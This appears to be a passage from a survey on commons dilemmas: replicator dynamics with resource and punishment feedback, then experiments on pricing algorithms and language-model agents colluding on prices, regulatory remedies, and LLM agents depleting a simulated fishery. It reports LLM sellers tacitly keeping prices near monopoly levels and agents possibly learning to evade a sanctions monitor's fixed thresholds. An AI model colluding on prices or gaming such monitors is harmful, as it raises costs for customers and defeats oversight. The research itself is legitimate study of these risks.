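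This population reaches the Nash equilibrium even though none of its members has worked out the game. In *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments*, Tilman, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021) point out that models of mindless imitation and models of perfect rationality give similar predictions only while the environment stays fixed. Once behaviour changes the environment, the predictions can differ widely.

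### When the resource responds

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, added a resource $n$ that runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full):

$$\dot{n} = n(1-n)\big[\theta x - (1-x)\big].$$

Defectors degrade the resource at rate 1 and cooperators restore it at rate $\theta$, so it grows only while more than $1/(1+\theta)$ of the population cooperates. The payoffs change gradually with the resource level $n$. Defecting gives the higher payoff when the resource is full and, in the main case, cooperating does when it is depleted. This might be true of bacteria that are short of a nutrient they produce, or of parents deciding on vaccination after an outbreak.

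The population then goes round in a circle. Cooperators restore the depleted resource, and abundance makes defection profitable. Defectors multiply and run the resource down until cooperation pays again. In the simplest version, the payoffs at $n=0$ are those at $n=1$ with the two strategies swapped, and the swings repeat for ever. With the payoffs that Weitz and colleagues use (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when only one defects) and $\theta = 2$,

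$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(1+x)(1-2n).$$

Suppose the resource starts half full and 80% of the population cooperates. If strategies and the resource change at the same pace, cooperation swings between 6% and 80%, and the resource between 11% and 89%. Over a full cycle, cooperation averages exactly one third, because that is the level at which the resource neither grows nor shrinks.

Swings of constant size depend on that exact symmetry. In general they grow or die out, depending on how one agent's choice affects the others near the balance point. If an extra cooperator makes cooperating more attractive to everyone else, small departures feed on themselves. Let $d_1$ and $c_1$ be a defector's advantage over a cooperator when the resource is full, against a defecting and a cooperating partner respectively. Let $d_0$ and $c_0$ be a cooperator's advantage over a defector when it is depleted, again against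 each type of partner. Weitz and colleagues prove that the swings grow if

$$\frac{d_1}{c_1} > \frac{d_0}{c_0},$$

and in their simulations the population settles down if the inequality is reversed. When the swings grow, the resource gets closer to zero each time and stays there longer. In the equations it always comes back, as in the fish-war model, but a real fish stock that falls a little lower in every cycle will probably not survive many of them.

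The cycle also requires restraint to be more rewarding than defecting when the resource is depleted. If defecting is still more rewarding then, the population collapses for good. It also collapses, from any mixed starting point, if restraint during depletion is more rewarding only when enough others show it too. Weitz and colleagues conclude that the tragedy can be avoided only if someone who cooperates among defectors in a depleted environment does better than the defectors, though this condition is not sufficient.

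Whether a given resource meets that condition is an empirical matter. In Gordon's fishery, each catch costs more as fish become scarce, and when boats leave because they are losing money, the pressure on the stock eases somewhat. But if the last fish sold for a high enough price, the boats would keep fishing.

### Why both careless and precise agents can fail

Imitators can copy only what others are already doing. Paarporn (2023), in *The madness of people*, replaced them with agents who compare the current payoffs of both options and usually choose the better one. If $g$ is the current advantage of cooperating, an agent who reconsiders chooses to cooperate with probability

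$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda g}}.$$

Paarporn calls $\lambda$ ($\beta$ in his notation) the level of rationality. At $\lambda = 0$, agents choose either option with equal probability, and at very high values they almost never choose the option with the lower current payoff.

In his example, $\theta = 0.8$, so the resource recovers only if at least 56% of the population cooperates. When it is depleted, an agent does better by cooperating only if more than a quarter of the others cooperate. Imitators always collapse in this setting. The table shows what the other agents do at four levels of $\lambda$. The middle column, calculated from his equations, gives the share that would cooperate if the resource stayed full.

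| $\lambda$ | Cooperating while the resource is full | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Collapse |
| 3 | 28% | Steady, with the resource at 54% |
| 6 | 15% | Cycles |
| 8 | 10% | Collapse |

At $\lambda = 0$, the agents ignore the resource's condition and only half of them cooperate, which is less than the 56% needed to sustain it. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.37, enough agents hold back when the resource is scarce that it settles at a positive level, which rises with $\lambda$. Above 5.68, the agents respond so sharply that they overshoot in both directions.

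When $\lambda$ is above about 7.84, agents exploit abundance so well that only a tenth of them still cooperate when the resource is full. By the time it has run down, too few cooperators remain for restraint to be worthwhile. At $\lambda = 8$, cooperation in a depleted environment recovers only if at least about 13% of agents cooperate at the start. Less precise agents escape this trap because some of them cooperate by mistake while the resource is abundant, and the recovery starts from them.

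"Rationality" here measures only how reliably agents choose the option with the highest current payoff. Even an agent with a very high $\lambda$ doesn't look ahead. In a large population that is still locally rational, because one person's restraint has almost no effect on the resource. The result shows that people who respond accurately to current payoffs can do worse together than people who sometimes make mistakes. It doesn't show that thinking harder about the future ruins a commons. The exact thresholds apply only to one set of payoffs, and Paarporn found the upper one by simulation.

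### When the punishment responds

Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, let enforcement respond instead of the resource. Punishment gets harsher as defection spreads and relaxes as cooperation returns, much as the halibut commission shortened the season when the fleet grew. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector who meets a cooperator would gain $T$, but punishment of strength $p$ (between 0 and 1) takes away the fraction $p$ of it. The cooperator in that encounter gets $S + \eta pT$. The two equations are

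$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\Big[x\big(1-(1-p)T\big) + (1-x)\big(S+\eta pT\big)\Big],$$

$$\dot{p} = p(1-p)\big[(1-x) - \theta x\big].$$

Each defector pushes punishment up at rate 1 and each cooperator pushes it down at rate $\theta$.

Ke and colleagues describe $\eta$ as the accuracy with which punishment targets defectors, but in the equations it is the fraction of the defector's loss from punishment that goes to the exploited cooperator. The size of that loss doesn't depend on $\eta$. If $\eta$ is negative, cooperators suffer from the punishment too. "Well-targeted" punishment in this model is therefore mostly punishment that compensates the victim.

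In their example $T = 2$, $S = -0.6$ and $\theta = 1$. Without punishment this is a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting brings 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −0.6 against a defector. At full strength, punishment removes the whole gain from exploiting a cooperator. A lone cooperator among defectors then gets $-0.6 + 2\eta$, while the defectors still get 0 from one another. What happens next depends on $\eta$:

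- At $\eta = 0.2$ the lone cooperator gets −0.2. Everyone defects, punishment stays at its maximum, and it achieves nothing, because defectors who meet only one another have no gains for it to take.
- At $\eta = 0.4$ the lone cooperator gets 0.2, so cooperation can start again under harsh punishment. But punishment then relaxes and defection returns. The population cycles.
- At $\eta = 0.6$ it also cycles, with swings that keep whatever size they started with.
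- At $\eta = 0.8$ the swings die out. Half the population cooperates, and punishment settles at 4/9 of its maximum.

The swings at $\eta = 0.4$ should keep growing, although Ke and colleagues call them a limit cycle, which would settle at a fixed size. Substituting $n = 1-p$ turns the equation for punishment into the resource equation of Weitz and colleagues, with lenient enforcement in the role of abundance, so their condition for growing swings applies. At $\eta = 0.4$ the two ratios are 0.6 and 0.2, which meets the condition, and the population should spend longer and longer stretches near full cooperation and near full defection. At $\eta = 0.6$ both ratios are 0.6, which gives the steady cycles.

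The temptation $T$ has no effect on the level at which cooperation settles. Punishment stops changing only when the upward push from defectors equals the downward push from cooperators, and that happens at

$$x^* = \frac{1}{1+\theta}.$$

With $\theta = 1$, cooperation settles at one half. If $T$ rises from 2 to 3, defection briefly spreads, punishment rises from 0.44 to 0.48, and cooperation returns to one half. Similarly, a thermostat runs the heating harder on a colder day but brings the room to the same temperature.

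The outcome depends on how readily punishment relaxes. If each cooperator relaxes it a quarter as fast as each defector tightens it ($\theta = 0.25$), cooperation settles at 80%. Average earnings rise from 0.56 to 0.83, where 1 is the most the group could earn, and punishment is barely harsher, at 0.48.

An enforcer that never relaxed would do even better. If $p$ stays at 0.6, with $\eta = 0.8$, a defector gets 0.8 from a cooperator, less than the 1 it would get by cooperating, and a cooperator gets 0.36 from a defector, more than the 0 it would get by defecting. Everyone therefore ends up cooperating. The adaptive enforcer falls short of this only because it eases off when it succeeds. Real authorities have reasons to ease off, since inspectors cost money and other problems compete for the budget. Enforcement is free in the model, so the model describes the effects of easing off but doesn't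 explain why an enforcer would do it. *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons* finds similar cycles in a model with inspections. If punishment is weak and inspections are rare, defection returns once the resource has recovered.

Adaptive punishment can also destroy cooperation that would have survived without it. Ke and colleagues set $S = 0.6$, so that cooperating is the better response to a defector and 37.5% of the population would cooperate without enforcement. Then they let punishment hurt cooperators as well ($\eta = -0.8$). Because fewer than half cooperate, punishment rises and drives out more cooperators, which raises punishment further until nobody cooperates. Antisocial punishment similarly reduces cooperation in laboratory experiments, though there it comes from other players rather than an authority.

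### Fines in good times and in bad

An enforcer could act before the resource becomes scarce. Cao, Hua and Liu (2026), in *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback*, compared a fine that applies while the resource is abundant with one that applies while it is scarce. The first is "proactive" only in the sense that the fine, a constant, is applied most heavily when the resource is full and fades as the resource runs down. Nobody in the model forecasts anything. Without a fine, agents gain more by defecting than by cooperating in both conditions.

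If the fine is large enough when the resource is plentiful, full cooperation with a full resource is stable. Collapse is also stable, because the fine almost disappears when the resource is nearly gone. Reaching the good outcome requires a very favourable start. In one example, a population that starts with 90% cooperating and the resource at 70% reaches it, while one that starts with 35% cooperating and the resource at 30% collapses. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) studies another model with this kind of feedback and also finds that the result depends on initial cooperation, as well as on temptation and punishment.

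Fines in bad times have less clear-cut effects. In the main example, 83% of the population must cooperate for the resource to recover, and defecting gains at most 1.5. With a fine of 1, only half the population cooperates, so the resource disappears. With a fine of 1.5, 83% cooperate, but the resource stays at only 11% of its maximum. With other payoffs, the share of the population that cooperates rises and falls in cycles.

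Cao and colleagues conclude that authorities should punish while conditions are still good. Their equations support this advice for a healthy resource, but less so for a damaged one. In the example just described, raising the scarcity fine to 4 would bring the resource to 65% from any mixed starting point, including those from which it collapses under the fine in good times. Weitz and colleagues likewise found that incentives in the depleted state were decisive. A fine slightly above 1.5 that applied at all times would work better than both schemes, since cooperating would then always yield the higher payoff. As with adaptive punishment, the case for enforcing only some of the time must rest on costs that the model leaves out.

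### Foresight, neighbours and strategy

Nearly all the agents so far respond to the present. Tilman and colleagues added some who extend the current trend of the environment into the future and take the expected payoffs into account. If $g$ is again the current advantage of restraint and $r$ the rate at which these forecasters discount the future, they act on

$$g + \frac{\dot{n}}{r}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial n}.$$

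When the resource is falling and scarcity favours restraint, the second term is positive, so forecasters start to hold back before doing so raises their earnings. A population made up entirely of sufficiently patient forecasters stops cycling. But forecasting slightly reduces earnings and has no use in a steady environment, so imitators do better there. The two types end up coexisting. In one simulation, forecasters made up only about 15% of the population, yet they shrank the swings considerably and raised everyone's earnings.

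Forecasters can't move the balance point, however. When the environment is steady, the second term is zero and they choose as everyone else does. They also forecast the resource without considering their own effect on it, unlike the two countries in the fish war. This kind of foresight removes the losses caused by the swings but doesn't resolve the underlying dilemma. Tilman and colleagues write that cycling populations earn even less than they would under an ordinary tragedy of the commons. In their main example, that can't mean less than under total collapse, because collapse gives a payoff of zero and no payoff is negative. Their simulations do show that cycling populations earn less than they would in a steady environment.

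In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) studied learning agents who risk a collapse of their environment, and found that giving more weight to future rewards can make cooperation worthwhile.

All the equations above also assume a very large population in which anyone can meet anyone else and everyone shares one resource. Local interaction can change the outcome. In *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), each place on a grid has its own resource, and a steady state replaces the cycles if the resource updates fast enough. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (2026) describes earlier work in which cooperation can do well when agents have few neighbours, and oscillations appear when they have many.

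The timing of feedback also matters. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, how fast the resource changes does not affect whether the swings grow or die out, but Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) show in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* that it can in a broader family of models. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2021) find in *Cooperator driven oscillation in a time-delayed feedback-evolving game* that a delay between cooperating and its effect on the resource can cause cycles by itself. Since inspectors, courts and fish stocks all respond late, cycles may be more common in practice than in models without delays.

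The most serious omission is that agents don't act strategically towards the enforcer. An imitator never defects in anticipation of weaker punishment, and never tries to influence who is punished. Ke and colleagues treat $\eta$ as a constant, but if defectors could push it from 0.8 to below 0.3, say by filing false reports, cooperation in their example would fall from half the population to zero, even with punishment at full strength.

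## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Two competing shops can each avoid cutting prices because they expect the other to retaliate, just as two countries can protect a shared fish stock. This solves the shops' dilemma but makes their customers pay more, so successful enforcement between the shops helps cause the harm.

Most research on pricing software uses one simple game. Two sellers set their prices at the same moment, period after period. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the share of potential customers who buy from seller $i$ is

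$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy nothing. A lower price attracts more customers but not all of them, because the two products differ slightly.

The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, in which both sellers charge 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.93 and earn 0.337 on each. Researchers place their results between these two points with a *collusion index*, which is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. Some calculate it from prices and others from profits.

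When sellers move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, their combined profit rises by 0.23 per potential customer, but customers lose 0.39. The share of potential customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%.

If both sellers charge the monopoly price, either can earn 0.412 for one period by cutting its price to 1.66. If the other then returns to the competitive price forever, as in a trigger strategy, the cut is profitable only for a seller with a discount factor below 0.39. Most of the experiments below use a discount factor of 0.95, so two sellers who understood the game could easily keep charging the monopoly price. It is less obvious that software would arrive at that price without being instructed to.

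### Programs that learn by trial and error

In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the experiment that most later work builds on. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes and replicates it. Each seller was a *Q-learning* program, which keeps a score for every possible price in every situation it might face. There were 15 possible prices, and a situation was the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period. Each program therefore faced 15 × 15 = 225 situations and kept 225 × 15 = 3,375 scores.

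After each period, the program moved the score of the price it had just charged 15% of the way towards a new estimate. This estimate was the profit it had earned plus 0.95 times the best score available in the new situation. At first the program often tried prices at random, but later it nearly always charged the price with the highest score. The two programs had no information about demand and no way to communicate except through their prices.

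Profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Calvano and his colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its price in response, and over the following periods both returned to their earlier prices. The researchers interpreted this short price war as punishment the programs had learned. That interpretation made the experiment famous because, in theory, punishment sustains tacit collusion.

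One objection was that learning took about a million periods, which is 114 years if prices change every hour. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used a newer method in which neural networks apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. His programs reached high prices within 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly changes, though profits rose only about 30% of the way to the monopoly level. He then made each program switch for one period to the price with the highest immediate profit. In 36% of these tests the switch lost money, because the other program retaliated for a period before gradually raising its price again. When the switch was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent or less.

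The 36% alone can't show that the programs had learned to punish, because 41% of such switches were unprofitable early in training, when prices were still near the competitive level. The price paths after a switch are better evidence, and they do show retaliation, at least in the cases that passed the test.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso doubt that the original programs had learned to punish. They trained 1,024 pairs and got the same price war. When they forced one program to cut its price, the rival cut its price too in all but 11 pairs, and prices took about five periods on average to recover. But when they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, the programs ended up at the same prices (or the same cycle of prices) from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

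They also calculated the most profitable plan against each program, with learning switched off. A single-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best plan earned 17.5% more than keeping the high price. The programs did not find this plan because they had stopped exploring alternatives. When the researchers paired programs from separate training runs, the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, which suggests that each program had learned a strategy suited to its training partner rather than a general strategy for collusion.

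This seems to deserve more weight than Frick's result, because a search over all possible plans is a much stricter test than a single price cut. Frick also tried cuts lasting five periods, and most of the cuts that had been unprofitable stayed unprofitable, but his programs have not been tested with the full search.

Customers pay the same high price whether punishment or ignorance sustains it, but what happens next depends on which it is. One seller with better software can end a high price sustained by ignorance. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explore enough do not collude. When punishment sustains the price, better software may only make the punishment more reliable. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also points out that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning much.

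### Sellers that run on language models

Language models need no training period in the market, so they avoid the problem of slow learning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents into the same pricing game for 300 periods. Each agent received the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The prompt didn't include the demand formula or say that the competitor was a computer.

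The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second mentioned risky or aggressive options and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Over the last 50 periods, prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They were clearly higher with the first prompt than with the second, and total profit came close to a monopolist's. Neither prompt mentioned retaliation or cooperation. An owner could write the first prompt in good faith and never learn that it had raised prices for every firm's customers.

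Agents with the first prompt also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such text affected prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plans with text about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This is good evidence that the written plans influenced the agents' choices, and researchers can't run the same test on a human manager.

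Actual retaliation was mild, according to estimates reported in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026). With the first prompt, when one agent's price was lower by 1, the other's was lower by about 0.10 in the next period, and roughly half of that change carried over into each later period. If one agent cut its price from 1.93 to 1.66, the other would lower its own by only 3 cents. This retaliation would cost the first agent about 0.03 in total, less than its immediate gain of 0.07. An agent might respond more harshly to a large cut than these averages imply. Still, the agents seem to have kept their prices up mostly because they expected a price war, even though the retaliation that occurred was too mild to justify that fear.

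Fish and colleagues report that their results persist with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The effect is weaker in other models. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, average prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second, and they seldom reached the monopoly level. The DeepSeek agents responded more strongly to each other's prices under the second prompt, where prices were lower. GPT-4 agents had responded more strongly under the prompt that produced higher prices, so higher prices don't always come with stronger retaliation.

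### When the sellers differ

In these experiments, both sellers ran on the same model with the same instructions. Real competitors differ, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies which differences matter. In its theory, collusion lasts only if each seller meets the earlier condition on patience and detection. A single seller that is too impatient, or whose rival can't see its prices, can therefore be enough to end the collusion.

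The test used agents based on a DeepSeek model, with ten runs per condition. The prompt set each agent's patience by giving it a discount factor of either 0.95 or 0. The last column of the table compares the average price with the competitive price for the same number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one caring only about today | 1.62 | 10% |
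| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | at least 15% |

Differences in patience, information or type of algorithm reduced the overcharge by half or more, while a difference in model size hardly changed it. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed.

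Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion also breaks down as sellers are added. They report price increases of 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five sellers, but they measure all three against the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers would compete harder, so the right benchmark, which the table uses, falls to 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. By that measure, three agents charge exactly what a monopolist with three products would, and five agents still overcharge by at least 15%, even though their prices never settled. Adding sellers does protect customers, but less than the published percentages suggest.

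*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared AI vendors by running four sellers on the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning set as low as possible. It tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of each. When all four sellers used the same model, the collusion index, here based on profits, was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT sellers scored low because of overpricing rather than competition. In most runs their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers and profit.

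On average, mixing the models did not significantly change the index, which was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in unmixed ones. Markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.73, above the 0.48 average of the all-Gemini and all-DeepSeek markets. Markets with two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.33, below the corresponding average of 0.52. With one seller of each model, the index was 0.02. Most of these individual differences are too uncertain to rely on, but the low index in the fully mixed market appeared in both halves of the data.

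Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05 for four sellers. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which those two models nearly stopped reacting. In markets with Gemini, prices usually started higher and stopped falling at a higher level.

Keppo and colleagues report that variety weakens collusion, while Lee finds that variety as such does not. These results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Keppo and colleagues changed the sellers' goals and what they could see, both of which in theory affect whether a threat of retaliation can work. Lee gave every seller the same goal and information and changed only the model's vendor, which alters a seller's habits, such as its first price, but not its incentives. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026)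 also found, in *Institutional AI*, that pairs of models from different vendors colluded about as much as identical pairs.

Even helpful differences between agents reduce the problem without eliminating it. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price. Prices were still 36% above that level when one agent was impatient, and 42% above it when one agent could not see its rival's prices.

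Lee's markets also show that prices can stay high with little punishment for undercutting. After the first 30 periods, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time. DeepSeek sellers settled about six cents below their Gemini competitors and earned more, and the Gemini sellers left this gap in place for the rest of the run. The textbook account, in which sellers avoid undercutting because it leads to punishment, doesn't fit this case well.

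### Written bans and published sanctions

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban with a system of sanctions in a different kind of market, where two firms decide how much of two products to make and prices depend on total output. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply. In earlier work by Lin and colleagues, language models divided this market between them, with each firm selling almost only the product it could make more cheaply.

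That earlier experiment shows why firms are tempted to divide the market. Each product costs one firm 40 per unit to make and the other firm 50, and its price is 100 minus half its total output. If the firms compete in both products, both prices are 63.3 and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only the product it can make more cheaply, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800 per round, which is 356 more.

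The researchers ran 90 markets with no rule, 90 with a prompt that banned collusion and market division, and 90 with sanctions. In the markets with sanctions, a program monitored output and market shares for signs of division. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. Firms could earn credits towards lower penalties by returning to competition. The rules were public, and the agents saw their current status each round. These penalties resemble the graduated penalties of Ostrom's irrigators, except that the agents had no part in writing them.

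| | No rule | Written ban | Published sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The fines were large enough to deter purely selfish firms. At the lowest rate, a firm that earned 1,800 from division would pay 630. That outweighs the extra 356 if a fine follows in at least 56% of rounds. At the highest rate, 20% is enough. But the threat alone was not sufficient, and the program issued 427 fines over the 90 runs and took some action against the firms in 81 of them.

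The result is strong, but the researchers measured collusion by specialisation and concentration, the same two things the program monitored. The agents had information about which categories were being monitored, so they may partly have learned to avoid the pattern that triggered fines. Total profits fell by 16%, but that includes the effect of the fines, so it doesn't show how much buyers gained. The researchers acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds, and propose revising the rules as loopholes appear.

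The evidence on written bans is contradictory, even for the same model. In the two-product market, GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it (an average score of 3.60 against 2.93). In the pricing game, when Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5 Mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Each condition had only five runs, but the effect was very large.

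A likely reason is that the instruction has an obvious meaning in the pricing game, where a firm avoids collusion by charging less. A firm that concentrates on the product it makes best may not recognise this as collusion. Even where bans work, the seller has to choose to include them, and a firm that profits from high prices has no reason to do so. Keppo and colleagues doubt that an authority could check whether a firm had included one.

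### Warnings, damages and a new entrant

Garra tested three measures in the pricing game with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first added a warning to the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second reduced each seller's profit in every period by its accumulated overcharge times a probability of detection, which a formula calculated from the average price. The third added a third seller, which picked prices at random around the old competitive level of 1.47. Garra used the two prompts from the GPT-4 experiment, and each figure below is the average of seven runs.

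| Measure | Price, first prompt | Collusion index, first prompt | Price, second prompt | Collusion index, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| New entrant | 1.33 | −0.37 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

With the first prompt, the warning removed more than half of the overcharge, and the damages removed nearly all of it. The entrant pushed prices below even the new competitive level of 1.38. That may be more competition than a regulator would want, and a real authority can't easily create a competitor that doesn't pursue profit. With so few runs, the ranking of these interventions is only suggestive.

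The damages worked even though the agents knew nothing about them. The agents saw only that high prices brought in less than expected, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had guessed why. The deductions averaged less than 5% of profits later in the runs. The damages acted as feedback rather than deterrence. Real law doesn't provide feedback in that form, because a court imposes one large penalty years later, if at all. An agent that learns only from its own recent profits would notice nothing until then, so its owner would have to tell it about the risk. The formula for damages also requires the regulator to know the competitive price, which is easy in a simulation but very hard in a real market.

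### Why damages lower the price and fines do not

Garra took the idea from the economist Joseph Harrington, who in 2005 modelled a cartel that risks detection. In that model, a fixed fine does not affect the cartel's long-run price. Damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price, and they lower it further if the damages multiple or the chance of detection rises.

A one-period version shows why. Let $\pi(p)$ be the cartel's total profit at price $p$ and $Q(p)$ its sales, and let $p^N$ be the competitive price. With probability $\phi$ the authority catches the cartel, which then pays a fixed fine $F$ and $m$ times the overcharge. The cartel chooses $p$ to maximise

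$$\pi(p) - \phi F - \phi m\,(p-p^N)\,Q(p).$$

The fine is the same at every price, so it doesn't affect which price the cartel chooses. If the expected fine exceeds the whole gain from collusion, the cartel won't form. If it is smaller, the cartel forms and charges the full monopoly price. Damages, by contrast, rise with the price, so they take away part of the gain from each increase.

Suppose a court in the two-seller game awards damages of three times the overcharge. If the authority catches one cartel in six, the cartel's most profitable price falls from 1.93 to 1.82. At a detection rate of 27% it falls to about 1.62, and at 30% it falls to the competitive price. A fixed fine would leave the price at 1.93 in all three cases, unless it were large enough to prevent the cartel.

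This holds only if the chance of detection doesn't depend on the price. If high prices attract inspectors, a cartel can lower its expected fine by charging less, so a fixed fine restrains it too. The sanctions of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues fall somewhere between these two cases. They took a percentage of all profit, including what a firm would have earned honestly, but stopped when the firm stopped dividing the market. An agent could therefore escape further fines by changing its behaviour, which it can't do when the fine is for past conduct.

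### Petrol stations, landlords and the law

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied as pricing software spread. According to Frick's summary, when nearby competitors had both adopted the software, their average margins rose gradually, by almost a third over a couple of years. When only one had adopted it, margins didn't change significantly. This fits the idea that the programs were reacting to each other, since software that just set better prices should have helped a station that adopted it alone. The result doesn't show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

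Fish and colleagues cite 2026 research in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others did. They also report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI in pricing. The increase in markups is weaker evidence of collusion, because a firm can also raise its markup by learning what each customer is willing to pay.

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and two programs that react to each other's public prices have not made one. Authorities have so far had more success challenging the sharing of information between sellers. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over the use of competing landlords' private data, and published a proposed settlement in 2026. Keppo and colleagues see their experiment as support for this approach, since prices fell sharply when one agent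 couldn't see its rival's. But many sellers post their prices publicly, and a rule about private data wouldn't apply to those prices.

Officials have also begun to warn companies that they remain responsible for their software. Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust enforcer at the Justice Department, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients to say nothing in public about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat such statements as a signal to competitors. The advice is sensible for each client, but it makes it harder for outsiders to find out why prices are high.

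Courts would then have to decide which seller to blame. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini usually kept the price up but earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers it was paired with. A court that blamed the seller leading prices upward would therefore have picked one of the firms that gained least. The highest earner was often a DeepSeek seller, so a court that assigned blame by profit would often have picked a firm that had mostly priced a few cents below everyone else.

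## Language-model agents sharing a renewable resource

The pricing agents profited at their customers' expense, but language-model agents that take too much from a shared fishery or store of energy run short themselves. Their reasons for doing so are harder to identify. In *rational depletion*, agents overuse a resource because their incentives favor it. The two countries in the solved fishery model overfish because each correctly expects its rival to take part of whatever it leaves. In *short-sighted depletion*, agents ruin a resource that their own goals gave them good reason to protect. Better information or more careful planning may prevent short-sighted depletion, but rational depletion continues until somebody changes the incentives.

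### The first simulated fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, all five choose their catches privately and at the same time. They then see what everyone took and can talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but the stock collapses for good if it falls below 5 tons. A run lasts 12 months. Agents that take 10 tons each per month end the year with 120 tons each, while agents that empty the lake in the first month get 20 each.

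Each model played 15 runs, five each in the fishery, a pasture and a polluted river, all with the same arithmetic. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the whole year in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never lasted the year and usually used up the resource within a month or two.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain this, because a selfish agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose the other four agents take 10 tons each every month. An agent that takes an extra ton now must give up two next month to restore the lake, because the fish it took would have doubled. A selfish agent should therefore hold back until the final month. But if it expects all five agents to grab what they can next month, it should take the extra ton now, because a ton left in the lake would become two and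 its share would be a fifth of that, or 0.4 tons.

The agents' expectations of one another therefore matter a great deal, and talking can change them. Agents that could talk overused the resource 21% less than those that couldn't, and 62% of their dialogue was negotiation. But the understandings they reached were fragile. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%.

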